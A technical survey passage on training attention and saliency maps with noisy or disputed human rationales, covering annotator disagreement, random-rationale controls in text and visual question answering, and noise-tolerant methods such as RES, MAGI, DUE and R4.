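Averaging is reasonable when annotators try to mark the same thing and make independent errors, but it can discard information when they apply different standards. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that annotators disagreed about the label of 49 per cent of HateXplain's training posts. For 43 per cent of the disputed posts in the test set, all three annotators chose either hateful or offensive but disagreed about which.

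On those posts, annotators who chose different labels highlighted about the same words (an overlap of 0.59) as annotators who chose the same label (0.57). Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the annotators had read the same content but disagreed about where offence becomes hatred. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Mathew and colleagues asked for highlights that justified the final class, and the person who highlighted a post wasn't always the person who had labelled it. Some of the matching highlights may therefore come from two people justifying the same label. Muhumuza and colleagues also acknowledge that three annotators are too few to distinguish a minority view from one person's misreading.

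A majority vote can remove a good reason for a minority label, as in an example from Muscato and colleagues. Two annotators called a post about immigration hate speech, and the third called it merely offensive. Only the third marked the word "idiot", which is a good reason for calling a post offensive but a weak one for calling it hate speech. The majority rationale leaves the word out. Combining every word that anyone marked would keep "idiot", but would treat it as a reason for the hate speech label, which no annotator used it to justify. To preserve this disagreement, a dataset has to keep each rationale with the label it was meant to justify.

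Words that only some annotators mark can still be informative. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found that, for all four of its models, HateXplain rationales were more sufficient when they included every word that any annotator had marked than when they included only the words that all annotators had marked. Part of this difference is expected, since the larger selection gives the model more of the post.

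The most direct way to separate errors from differences of opinion is to ask the annotators. *ToxiREX* (2026) did this for questions about toxic comments, though not for highlighted words. Annotators could call a discrepancy an error, a subjective difference, or "orthogonal", meaning that both answers were correct. Their original answers were identical for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72 per cent for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and annotators usually accepted that the other reading was valid.

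Few projects can go back to their annotators, but any project can store each person's marks separately. If "this" and "film" both have an average mark of 1/3, one annotator may have highlighted the whole phrase, or two may each have marked one of the words by mistake. Storing the marks separately preserves this difference, which averaging loses.

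## What wrong labels do to the trained model

When annotators make random mistakes, an alignment loss trains attention towards the average of their rationales, which can still give the right word the most weight. Even then, the model's prediction may not depend on that word.

### Training towards the average rationale

Suppose many annotators each mark one word of "I hate this long movie". They mark "hate" 70 per cent of the time and mistakenly mark each of the other four words 7.5 per cent of the time. Each rationale gives a target of 1 for the marked word and 0 for the rest, so the average target q_i is 0.70 for "hate" and 0.075 for every other word.

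The text is the same each time, so a single set of attention weights has to serve for all these targets. The expected KL divergence is

E[Σ t_i log(t_i / a_i)] = E[Σ t_i log t_i] − Σ q_i log a_i

Only the last term depends on the attention, so we can rewrite the right-hand side as a constant plus Σ q_i log(q_i / a_i), the KL divergence between the average target and the attention. This divergence is zero when a_i = q_i for every word and positive otherwise. The right-hand side is therefore smallest when the attention is 0.70 on "hate" and 0.075 on each other word, so "hate" still ranks first. With the errors spread evenly over four words, "hate" would rank first as long as annotators marked it more than 20 per cent of the time.

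Squared error has the same optimum, but absolute error does not. When each rationale is a single word, the expected total absolute error is 2 − 2 Σ q_i a_i, which is lowest when "hate" gets all the attention.

The derivation assumes that annotators err independently, that the classification loss does not pull the attention weights away from the average, and that the network can produce the average but cannot memorise the mistakes in each text. In practice a text has a few rationales, often just one, so most of the averaging has to be across texts. If annotators mark "hate" in most of the reviews that contain it, the network can learn to attend to that word in general. A large network trained for many epochs on a small dataset might memorise the individual mistakes instead.

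The average is also over targets rather than marks, so short careless rationales count for more per word than longer careful ones. An annotator who carelessly marks only "movie" gives it a target of 1, while a careful one who marks both "hate" and "awful" gives each word 0.5.

Adding annotators does not average out systematic omissions. If 80 per cent of annotators mark only "hate" in "I hate this awful movie" and the rest mark "awful" as well, the average target is 0.90 for "hate" and 0.10 for "awful".

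With few rationales, even random errors matter. In the first example, the standard error of the average for "hate" is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), or 0.26 for three rationales and 0.05 for a hundred. With three, there is a 22 per cent chance that another word's average equals or exceeds that of "hate".

Even a biased average can make a classifier more accurate. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) studies training that allows only classifiers whose explanations roughly meet given constraints. Its error bound has two main parts: the error of the best classifier that meets the constraints, and a term that grows with the variety of classifiers that do. Constraints shrink the second part because fewer classifiers can fit the training labels by chance, but wrong constraints can raise the first by excluding the best classifier.

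The bound also includes a margin for having only k explanations. Part of this margin is √(ln(4/δ) / 2k), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For δ = 0.05, this part is 0.15 with 100 explanations and 0.015 with 10,000. When k is small, a classifier can meet the constraints on the explained texts and break them everywhere else. The bound is about accuracy, and Pukdee and colleagues derive it mainly for constraints on gradients, not on attention weights.

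### When the two losses conflict

Wrong labels might also make attention less faithful, because the network could learn to rely less on the supervised attention weights when making predictions. No one appears to have tested this directly.

Suppose a classifier predicts sentiment from the attention-weighted sum of the evidence in each word's vector. In "I hate this movie", the evidence is −4 for "hate" and 0 for the other words. With a weight of 0.90 on "hate", the total is −3.6, which a logistic output turns into a 97 per cent probability of "negative". If the annotators consistently mark "movie", which carries no sentiment, moving 0.90 of the attention there and leaving 0.05 on "hate" lowers the alignment loss. But it raises the classification loss, because the total shrinks to −0.2 and the probability of "negative" falls to 55 per cent.

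The network can lower both losses if it changes something besides the attention. Earlier layers could move the evidence of −4 from "hate" to the position of "movie", which would bring the total back to −3.6. Or training could make the evidence in "hate" 18 times as strong, so that a weight of 0.05 is enough. Either way, the prediction still comes from "hate" while the heat map shows "movie". Accurate marks create less pressure toward such changes, because attention on "hate" lowers both losses.

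Ordinary annotation noise may not have this effect. Random mistakes are hard to predict from the text, so they mostly flatten the attention, and a weight of 0.70 on "hate" still gives the classifier plenty of evidence. The conflict should be stronger when annotators regularly mark words the model doesn't need, as may have happened with the long rationales in MPQA. Ferreira and colleagues also found the mismatch with mostly sensible marks, so it doesn't require noise.

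A direct test would be to train the same network on rationales with more and more errors and measure faithfulness each time. Each existing experiment covers part of this.

### Random words in place of rationales

Herrewijnen and colleagues replaced the rationale for each text with the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the words humans had marked wherever possible. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later variant, on film reviews, hate speech and arguments for or against a topic. They supervised the classification token's attention in the final layer and averaged the results over three random seeds.

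The table shows some of their results for BERT with KL divergence. The two AUC columns show how well attention and SHAP scores, respectively, agree with the human rationales, so both measure plausibility.

| Training data | Words supervised | F1 | Attention AUC | SHAP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 long film reviews | None | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 500 long film reviews | Human rationales | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
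| 500 long film reviews | Random words | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 6,541 short film reviews | None | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 6,541 short film reviews | Human rationales | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 6,541 short film reviews | Random words | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

On the 500 long reviews, random words improved classification exactly as much as human rationales. This was common across datasets and losses, in-domain and out, though not universal. With 100 long reviews and squared error, F1 was 0.57 without supervision, 0.71 with human rationales and 0.41 with random words. (The published in-domain results for BERT on hate speech repeat those for short film reviews, so they can't count as separate evidence.)

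The researchers suggest that supervising attention, whether with human rationales or random words, adds noise to training and so prevents overfitting. To check this, they shuffled the class labels, so that a network could lower its training loss only by memorising. BERT without attention supervision began to overfit after about 100 training steps. The supervised networks did not converge, and their loss curves looked much alike for rationales and random words. A penalty that spread attention evenly over the whole text performed about as well as no supervision, so flattening the weights alone doesn't seem to help.

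Some of the larger gains probably arose because training had failed without attention supervision. With 200 short reviews, BERT without this supervision scored only 0.37, close to the 0.33 of a classifier that gives every text the same label. Adding supervision with a squared-error loss raised the score to 0.87 with human rationales and 0.86 with random words. The learning rate, which the researchers tuned separately for each loss, may explain the difference.

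Stacey and colleagues got a different result on sentence pairs, where shuffled targets made accuracy lower than the unsupervised model's. They trained on about 550,000 pairs, so there was probably much less overfitting for the added noise to prevent.

SHAP explanations did not improve along with attention. On the short reviews, training attention on human rationales raised its AUC from 0.49 to 0.83, while the AUC of SHAP fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Across all the experiments, how well SHAP agreed with human rationales was unrelated to how well attention did, but it rose with F1, so models that classified better relied more on sensible words.

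The random-word results are only weak evidence on the conflict hypothesis. The random words mostly excluded the human-marked ones, so attention that had learned to favour the random words should have an AUC below 0.50, but the table shows 0.59 and 0.61. The random targets probably never moved attention far enough to put the two losses in serious conflict.

### Where human marks beat random words

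Random words were a poor substitute in the earlier punctuation experiment, where the training data contained a planted shortcut. The table gives F1 for BERT with squared error, on test reviews with the punctuation flipped and on unchanged ones.

| Training reviews with the shortcut | Test reviews | No supervision | Human rationales | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Flipped | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
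| 25% | Unchanged | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 50% | Unchanged | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 75% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Unchanged | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Herrewijnen and colleagues left exclamation and question marks out of the random words, so supervision with either random words or human rationales penalised attention to the shortcut. Only the human rationales made much difference, so it mattered which words received the attention instead.

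The model still relied heavily on punctuation. Its F1 was 0.27 on flipped reviews, well below the 0.50 of random guessing, but 1.00 when the punctuation followed the training pattern. Human rationales were most useful on unchanged reviews when three-quarters of the training data had the shortcut, raising F1 from 0.55 to 0.83.

The benefit also depended on the loss function. With 25 per cent shortcuts, the order loss left BERT's score on flipped reviews at 0.07. For DeBERTa, absolute error raised that score from 0.51 to 0.73 with human rationales and to 0.52 with random words, but the scores varied widely between seeds. For squared error, DeBERTa's published averages are identical for human rationales and random words in every column, which looks like a copying error. Increasing λ made the human rationales more effective.

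SHAP did not detect this change in behaviour. With 25 per cent shortcuts and squared error, the AUC for its agreement with human rationales was 0.59 without supervision and 0.58 with it. The AUC is not very sensitive here. It would rise by only about 0.04 if 20 punctuation marks in a review of average length fell from the top of the SHAP ranking to the bottom. The flat SHAP scores on ordinary data are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that supervision did not change the models' reasoning.

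### The earlier case of visual question answering

Researchers had run into the same problem six years earlier in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Their models often ignored the picture and gave the most common answer for that type of question. Two methods, HINT and SCR, were meant to correct this by training the model to be more sensitive to the regions people considered relevant. Both measure sensitivity with a gradient, which is how much the probability of an answer changes with a region's vector, so neither method supervises attention weights.

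Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. In two others they used random scores, drawn either once or afresh on every pass through the data. They tested on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test. The model's accuracy on it was 40.1 per cent before either method was applied.

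| Regions supervised | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, new on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

None of the differences between rows was statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on 89 to 97 per cent of them.

The improvement seems to come from unlearning the common answers. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data. HINT with human cues raised accuracy from 41.1 to 65.2 per cent on yes/no questions, but only from 12.0 to 13.8 per cent on number questions, which depend more on finding things in the picture. Training accuracy fell from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent. On a dataset where the common answers are the same in training and testing, accuracy on new questions also fell, from 64.4 to 61.3 per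 cent.

Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the human cues and added a loss that trains the model to give every answer a score of zero. The model reached 48.9 per cent when they applied this loss to a fixed 1 per cent of the training data.

Training changed HINT's answers far more than it changed the regions they depended on. Human cues had a small effect on the model's sensitivities, whose rank correlation with human scores was 0.10, compared with 0.05 for fixed random cues and 0.01 for the original model. But even with human cues, for 70 per cent of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant.

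*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that the marks can matter if training makes more use of them. Besides aligning gradients with the human marks, the method trains the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone and to be uncertain when given only the unmarked ones. On generated scenes, out-of-domain accuracy rose from 36.8 to 43.8 per cent with exact masks and fell to 33.3 per cent with random marks. The same pattern held on two datasets of real photographs. Random marks probably hurt accuracy because they train the model to answer from regions that don't contain the answer. The researchers also tried supervising attention weights, but did not pursue this because it looked ineffective in early experiments.

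They also compared about four million predictions with their explanations. Among faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5 per cent for the least plausible to about 90 per cent for the most plausible. Plausibility had practically no relation to correctness when the explanation was unfaithful. This is a correlation, but it suggests that making an explanation more plausible helps only if it describes what the model does.

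### Marks that are partly wrong

Real rationales lie somewhere between perfect and random. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) gradually damaged human rationales, but they fed them to an already trained model instead of training on them. Their BERT model answered 68 per cent of MultiRC reading-comprehension questions correctly from the full text, and 74 per cent from the human rationale alone. The advantage lasted until they had deleted about 40 per cent of the rationale's words. Adding an equal number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On fact checking and sentence pairs, the rationale had to keep more than 90 per cent of its words to beat the full text.

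A missing input word can do more harm than an extra one, because a model can ignore the extra word but can't recover the missing one. This difference may be smaller when labels supervise attention, because the target weights sum to 1. If an annotator correctly marks "hate" and "awful", each gets a target of 0.50. Marking a third word by mistake lowers both targets to 0.33. Failing to mark "awful" lowers its target to zero, but the word remains in the text for the model to use.

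*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) adds noise to the text but leaves the marks unchanged. Replacing all the marked words in a set of training sentence pairs with noise lowered BERT's accuracy from 90 to 69.7 per cent, while replacing the unmarked words lowered it to 74.9. The marked words evidently carried more of the useful signal, but the result doesn't show how wrong marks affect a model.

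*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) studies accidental label errors, and one of its methods supervises attention weights. Its models receive a list of detected objects instead of the raw picture. An object usually counts as relevant if its box overlaps the region that the dataset marks as relevant, regardless of how the detector classified it. This selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only about 2.6 of them also matched in content. Many relevant objects were also missing from the input.

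With these faulty marks and inputs, attention supervision slightly lowered out-of-domain accuracy, from 43.2 to 42.3 per cent. The researchers then added the missing objects to the training data and tested on questions whose relevant objects had all been detected. Accuracy was 62.5 per cent without supervision, 64.0 with the overlap-based marks and 66.2 with marks also checked for content. Correcting the marks therefore more than doubled the gain from supervision, though part of the improvement may come from the form of the targets, because the overlap-based marks were graded and the corrected ones were all-or-nothing.

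In interactive learning, a person corrects a model's explanations during training. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) tests how bad feedback affects six such methods. The images were handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. For most methods, correct feedback marked the whole square as a wrong reason, incomplete feedback marked only its top half, and arbitrary feedback marked an area that contained neither the square nor the digit. HINT instead rewards saliency on the digit. None of the methods supervises attention weights. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a model trained without feedback, which scored 78.9 per cent.

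| Method | Correct | Incomplete | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients (RRR) | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM (RRR-G) | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 |
| Penalty on influence functions (RBR) | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition (CDEP) | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| Reward on Grad-CAM (HINT) | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| Extra pictures with the marked area altered (CE) | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

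Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods are generally robust. Four of the six tolerated incomplete feedback well on digits, but the losses were mostly larger on pictures of clothing. For example, the gain from penalizing input gradients fell from 31.1 to 24.2 points.

They also found that training tended to improve the supervised explanation more than the others, except with HINT. In the model trained on input gradients, the share of the square that the gradients highlighted fell from 23 per cent to zero after correct feedback, while the share that LIME highlighted fell from 60 per cent to 32. Some of that remaining 32 per cent may be LIME's error, because the model's accuracy had fully recovered. The researchers did not report these scores for arbitrary feedback, so we can't tell whether wrong marks widen the gap between the supervised explanation and the others, as the conflict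 hypothesis predicts.

Contextual decomposition gained almost as much from meaningless marks as from correct ones. Without the arbitrary-feedback test, its 18.2-point gain would have looked like proof that the model had learned from people. An accuracy gain over an unsupervised model therefore doesn't show that training used the content of the rationales. To show that, human marks have to do better than random or irrelevant marks under the same training, which they did in the punctuation experiment but not with HINT and SCR. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) notes that researchers in visual question answering still judge such methods mainly by accuracy, and much less by whether the model relies on the right part of the image.

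## Training methods that tolerate noisy labels

An ordinary alignment loss treats every human mark as correct, so it penalises a model for ignoring a careless mark or for using a relevant region that the annotator left out. Several training methods soften this penalty, and each assumes a particular kind of annotation error. Most supervise saliency maps rather than attention weights.

### Tolerating errors in a single mask

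Two methods for training image classifiers, GRADIA and HAICS, treat human masks as accurate. GRADIA penalises the absolute difference between the saliency map and a mask of the relevant pixels. HAICS uses cross-entropy, and its masks mark irrelevant regions as well as relevant ones.

RES, the method of Gao and colleagues, assumes that masks have inaccurate boundaries and leave out relevant regions. An annotator can mark a pixel as relevant (H = 1), mark it as irrelevant (H = −1) or leave it unmarked (H = 0). The saliency M of each pixel lies between 0 and 1. RES compares the two as follows:

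1. Find the threshold a that puts as many marked pixels as possible on the correct side, with relevant pixels at or above a and irrelevant ones below it. Give each pixel a value B of 1 if its saliency reaches the threshold and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Measure the distance between B and H, subtract a tolerance α, and penalise only what is left: max(0, distance(B, H) − α).
3. Blur the human mask so that it fades at the edges, and add the distance between M and the blurred mask. A version called RES-G uses a fixed Gaussian blur, and RES-L learns the blur during training.
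4. Leave unmarked pixels out of both distances.

The threshold adapts as the saliency maps change, because the search for it uses the current maps. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so the training loss uses a steep but smooth curve instead.

The tolerance comes from the triangle inequality. If M* is the ideal saliency map, then

distance(M, H) ≤ distance(M, M*) + distance(M*, H)

If the human mask is α away from the ideal map, subtracting α from the distance between the model's map and the human mask leaves at most the model's distance from the ideal, so the penalty is positive only when the model's map is wrong. The penalty can also be zero when the map is wrong, because the map and the ideal may lie on opposite sides of the human mask. Nobody knows the ideal map in practice, so Gao and colleagues chose α based on the network's accuracy on 750 validation images.

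Suppose a face fills the left column and the centre of a 3 × 3 picture. The annotator wrongly marks the top middle cell as relevant and leaves the centre and the bottom left unmarked. To blur the mask, we count cells marked relevant as 1 and all others as 0, then set each cell's target to half its own value plus half the average value of the cells that share a side with it. The last two columns of the table give the absolute differences that GRADIA and step 3 of RES would penalise.

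| Cell | Face? | Human mark | Saliency | Blurred target | GRADIA | RES, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | yes | relevant | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Top middle | no | relevant | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Top right | no | irrelevant | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Middle left | yes | relevant | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Centre | yes | none | 0.7 | – | 0.70 | 0 |
| Middle right | no | irrelevant | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
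| Bottom left | yes | none | 0.6 | – | 0.60 | 0 |
| Bottom middle | no | none | 0.1 | – | 0.10 | 0 |
| Bottom right | no | irrelevant | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Blurring lowers the penalty for ignoring the wrongly marked cell from 0.80 to 0.47. Leaving out unmarked cells removes the penalties of 0.70 and 0.60 on parts of the face the annotator missed.

The tolerance, α, has less effect. Any threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.8 puts five of the six marked cells on the correct side. The exception is the top middle cell, where B is −1 and H is 1, so the mean absolute difference over the six cells is 2/6 = 0.33. Gao and colleagues used an α of 0.001 for one task and 0.01 for the other, which would cover almost none of this difference. In a large picture, measured the same way, an α of 0.01 would allow one marked pixel in 200 to be on the wrong side.

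Leaving unmarked pixels out of the loss also has a risk. If an annotator marks nothing as irrelevant, the loss barely penalizes a saliency map that is bright over the whole picture.

### What the RES experiments measured

Gao and colleagues trained a ResNet50 image network with Grad-CAM saliency maps on two tasks: classifying people in photographs as men or women, and telling natural scenes from urban ones. Each task had 100 training images. The table gives averages over five runs. Overlap is the intersection over union with human masks, in per cent.

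| Method | Gender: accuracy | Gender: overlap | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask supervision | 68.35 | 13.68 | 93.42 | 38.55 |
| GRADIA | 70.01 | 16.66 | 95.03 | 39.60 |
| HAICS | 69.29 | 17.56 | 94.89 | 41.29 |
| RES-G | 71.33 | 22.97 | 95.91 | 45.97 |
| RES-L | 70.39 | 23.60 | 95.53 | 44.64 |

The gains in overlap are much larger than the gains in accuracy, but they show only plausibility, because the test masks are human labels too. If the annotators share a habit, such as outlining faces but not hair, a network that learns the habit will score higher. Three people also rated the saliency maps. Their average scores out of 5 were 4.40 and 4.35 for the two versions of RES, 3.95 for HAICS, 3.92 for GRADIA and 3.79 for the unsupervised network. The researchers did not test whether the networks relied on the highlighted regions.

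Gao and colleagues did not vary the errors in the masks, so their experiments also don't show how much of the gain comes from tolerating errors. Even with α = 0, RES clearly outperformed the unsupervised network on the gender task. They also derive an error bound, with terms for the size of the network, the number of training images and how well training minimises the loss. None of these terms depends on how wrong the masks are, and the bound compares the trained network with the one that best fits the combined loss, which already includes the human marks.

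The best evidence that a training method can tolerate noisy labels comes from smaller training sets. With 10 or 20 gender images, GRADIA and HAICS were less accurate than the unsupervised network, while RES remained more accurate. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two simpler methods overfit the errors in the masks. But those methods might also lose accuracy with perfect masks, if requiring a saliency map to match an all-or-nothing target is too strict for so few images.

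Pukdee and colleagues found that much cruder explanations can also help. They derived the explanations from hand-written rules, such as checking whether a restaurant review contains "delicious", and used the approximate gradient of a single rule to constrain the classifier. This outperformed the comparison methods at most of the training-set sizes they tried. As with RES, the result is about classification, not faithfulness.

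### Combining several incomplete annotations

When several people have marked the same image, a training method can use the differences between their masks to estimate where each person tends to go wrong. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) apply this to medical scans in *MAGI*. They assume that some radiologists outline a lesion tightly and others generously, that many skip some of the scans, and that the records don't show who drew which mask.

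MAGI first combines the available masks for a scan by keeping the pixels that at least half of them include. A generator network then takes the scan, the combined mask and a vector representing one annotator's habits, and produces a mask that annotator might have drawn. It does this for every annotator, including those who skipped the scan.

To train the generator, MAGI has to work out which real mask belongs to which annotator. It pairs the real masks with generated ones so that the total pixel difference is as small as possible. Suppose a scan has two real masks, and these are their differences from three generated ones:

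| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mask A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Real mask B | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Both real masks, A and B, are closest to annotator 1, but only one can be assigned to that annotator. Assigning B to annotator 1 and A to annotator 2 gives a total difference of 4, while the reverse gives 8. MAGI therefore uses the first pairing, and uses the generated mask for annotator 3, whose real mask is missing.

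The classifier's Grad-CAM map then trains against all the generated masks, with a learned weight w_u for each annotator:

Σ w_u × distance(generated mask u, saliency map), where Σ w_u = 1

Zhang and colleagues intend the weights to favour annotators whose masks contain less noise, but training adjusts the weights to minimise this sum. If the three distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and no weight can be negative, the sum is smallest when annotator 1 gets all the weight. The loss therefore favours the annotator who agrees most with the network. That may well exclude a mask with random errors, but if the network relies on a shortcut, it could also favour an annotator whose mask happens to include the shortcut.

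The researchers added artificial noise by switching pixels on and off along the boundaries of the masks. With 40 training scans of the pancreas, MAGI reached an accuracy of 90.0 per cent, compared with 85.1 without masks, 88.8 with the simple consensus of the noisy masks and 89.9 with RES-G. With 100 lung scans, the corresponding figures were 69.0, 66.4, 67.4 and 68.6. The gain over RES-G is under half a point in both cases, and the paper gives no spread across runs. (The published pancreas scores for HAICS and for picking one mask at random are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.)

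Measured against the reference masks, the consensus of the generated masks had 33 per cent less squared error than the noisy consensus for the pancreas and 25 per cent less for the lungs. This error measures the quality of the repaired labels, and the paper does not measure the faithfulness of the saliency maps trained on them.

In 2021, Arous, Dolamic and colleagues introduced MARTA, a Bayesian model that learns an attention-based text classifier and the reliability of each crowd worker together, so rationales from more reliable workers have more influence on training. They reported improvements in both accuracy and the quality of explanations.

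A simple calculation shows why reliability matters. Suppose two annotators are each right about a word 60 per cent of the time, and a third is right 90 per cent of the time. The first two mark "movie" as a reason for a negative label and the third does not. If "movie" was equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant beforehand and the annotators err independently, the odds that it is relevant are

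(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.25

The probability is therefore 0.20, although a majority vote would keep the word.

In practice, annotators' reliabilities are unknown, so a method has to infer them from agreement with other annotators or with the model. If all the annotators omit the same relevant word, they will all appear reliable. *QuMATL* (2025) raises a related objection to MAGI and similar methods, which model each annotator separately and ignore correlations between them. Two radiologists who trained together might make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

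Estimating reliability also assumes that each example has one right answer. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) drops this assumption and tries to learn how each person labels and explains. The method trains a separate adapter, a small addition to a language model, for each annotator, and was tested on two sentence-pair tasks. It imitates annotators' explanations instead of supervising a classifier's attention. It also used hundreds of annotations from each person, so new annotators with only a few examples remain a problem.

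### Filling the gaps in a three-dimensional mask

A medical scan may have many slices, and a radiologist marks only a few of them. In *DUE*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2024) treat those marks as correct and assume that errors arise when a computer marks the remaining slices, especially those far from a slice the radiologist marked.

DUE splits the scan into blocks, each with a marked slice at either end. A diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, produces the missing outlines from the two marked ones. It repeats this several times, and DUE uses the variance of each voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) across the repetitions as a measure of uncertainty. A voxel that is inside the lesion in nine of ten repetitions has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one that is inside in five of ten has a variance of 0.25. Repeating the generation is slow, so a second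 network learns to predict the uncertainty directly.

DUE then converts the uncertainty into a weight and multiplies the generated mark by it, whereas RES leaves doubtful regions out of the loss. If a voxel has a mark of 1 and a weight of 0.3, DUE trains the saliency map towards 0.3 at that point, so the network learns to give the voxel less importance because its mark is uncertain. The variance also doesn't reflect a radiologist's own mistakes. If both marked slices include the same healthy tissue, the repetitions will probably all include it too, and the uncertainty will be low.

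Zhao and colleagues report better predictions and explanations on medical scans. For pictures without a human mask, *MEGL* (2024) adjusts the saliency maps so that their distribution matches that of the human masks in the dataset. This constrains the maps as a group but doesn't identify the relevant region in a particular picture.

### Reweighting errors and choosing rationales

Carton and colleagues changed how select-then-predict models learn from human rationales because omitting parts of a rationale harms predictions more than adding to it. They used the rationales to train the selector's mask, so their experiments do not supervise attention weights either.

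Their first change makes it more costly for the selector to miss a marked word than to include an unmarked one. If m_i is 1 for a marked word and 0 otherwise, the loss on word i is multiplied by

1 + λ m_i

With λ = 4, missing a marked word costs five times as much. Suppose that 20 per cent of annotators mark "awful" in "I hate this awful movie", because the rest consider "hate" sufficient. Under the ordinary loss, the best selection probability for "awful" is 0.20. With the extra weight it is

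(5 × 0.2) / (5 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.56

The selector would now usually include the word. Reweighting can therefore make up for some systematic omissions if at least a few annotators mark the missing word. It also makes the selector include more of the words that people mark by mistake.

The second change selects whole sentences by averaging the scores of their words. The third lets the predictor read the full text, with a tag on each word showing whether the selector chose it. The predictor can then recover from a bad selection, but unselected words can now affect the prediction. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that the tags give only a weak guarantee that the model uses the selected words.

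The fourth change tries to choose which rationales to learn from. During training, the predictor classifies each text from its human rationale alone. If the answer is wrong, the selector ignores that rationale. On MultiRC, 26 per cent of human rationales led a trained BERT model to the wrong answer. Given the full text, the model answered 27 per cent of those questions correctly.

The researchers trained models with 72 combinations of these changes for MultiRC, 72 for FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI. The table shows the accuracy of the best combination for each dataset.

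| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without rationales | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Select-then-predict, ordinary supervision | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best combination | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

The gains over BERT were statistically significant for MultiRC and FEVER but not for e-SNLI. Choosing the best of so many models probably exaggerates these gains somewhat. A regression across all the models better isolates the effect of each change. Giving extra weight to marked words had the largest positive effect overall, adding about 1.7 points on MultiRC and 0.7 on FEVER. On MultiRC, the best model found 78 per cent of the marked words, compared with 53 per cent under ordinary supervision.

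Ignoring unhelpful rationales made no significant difference to accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it by 0.6 points on FEVER and 3.2 on e-SNLI. The selector also agreed less with people than before, even on the rationales that this method kept. On FEVER, for example, the F1 score for this agreement fell from 79.0 to 61.2. Carton and colleagues suggest that the selector had too little left to learn from.

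The filter can also reject a rationale because of the predictor's limitations rather than an annotator's mistake. For example, it could discard the correct highlights "sits" and "laying", which had low sufficiency in an earlier experiment. The model has the most to learn from people in such cases, and the filter removes them.

The best combinations all used tags instead of hiding the unselected words, and none used the filter. The experiments measured accuracy and agreement with human rationales, but did not test whether the predictors relied on the tagged words.

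### When the explanation is unstable

While the methods above address errors in human marks, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses a problem with the model's gradients. In a large network, the gradient at one point can be very different from the gradient a short distance away. Training on such a gradient may fail to remove a shortcut even if every human mask is perfect.

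Suppose a classifier's output depends on the shade s of an irrelevant square in the corner of a picture:

f(s) = 4(s − 0.5)²

At s = 0.5, the gradient is zero, so a penalty on the gradient is also zero, even though the classifier uses the square. Changing the shade to 0.9 raises the output by 0.64, and the gradient there is 3.2.

Their method, R4, looks for the worst gradient in a neighbourhood of the training image. Its masks are the reverse of rationales, since m is 1 for features that people consider irrelevant and 0 for the rest. The older gradient penalty, RRR, is the size of m × ∇f(x). R4 replaces it with

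max over changes ξ no larger than ε of the size of m × ∇f(x + m × ξ)

In the example, with ε = 0.4, the quantity to be reduced rises from 0 to 3.2. The changes affect only the irrelevant features, so the loss does not restrict the network's use of the other features.

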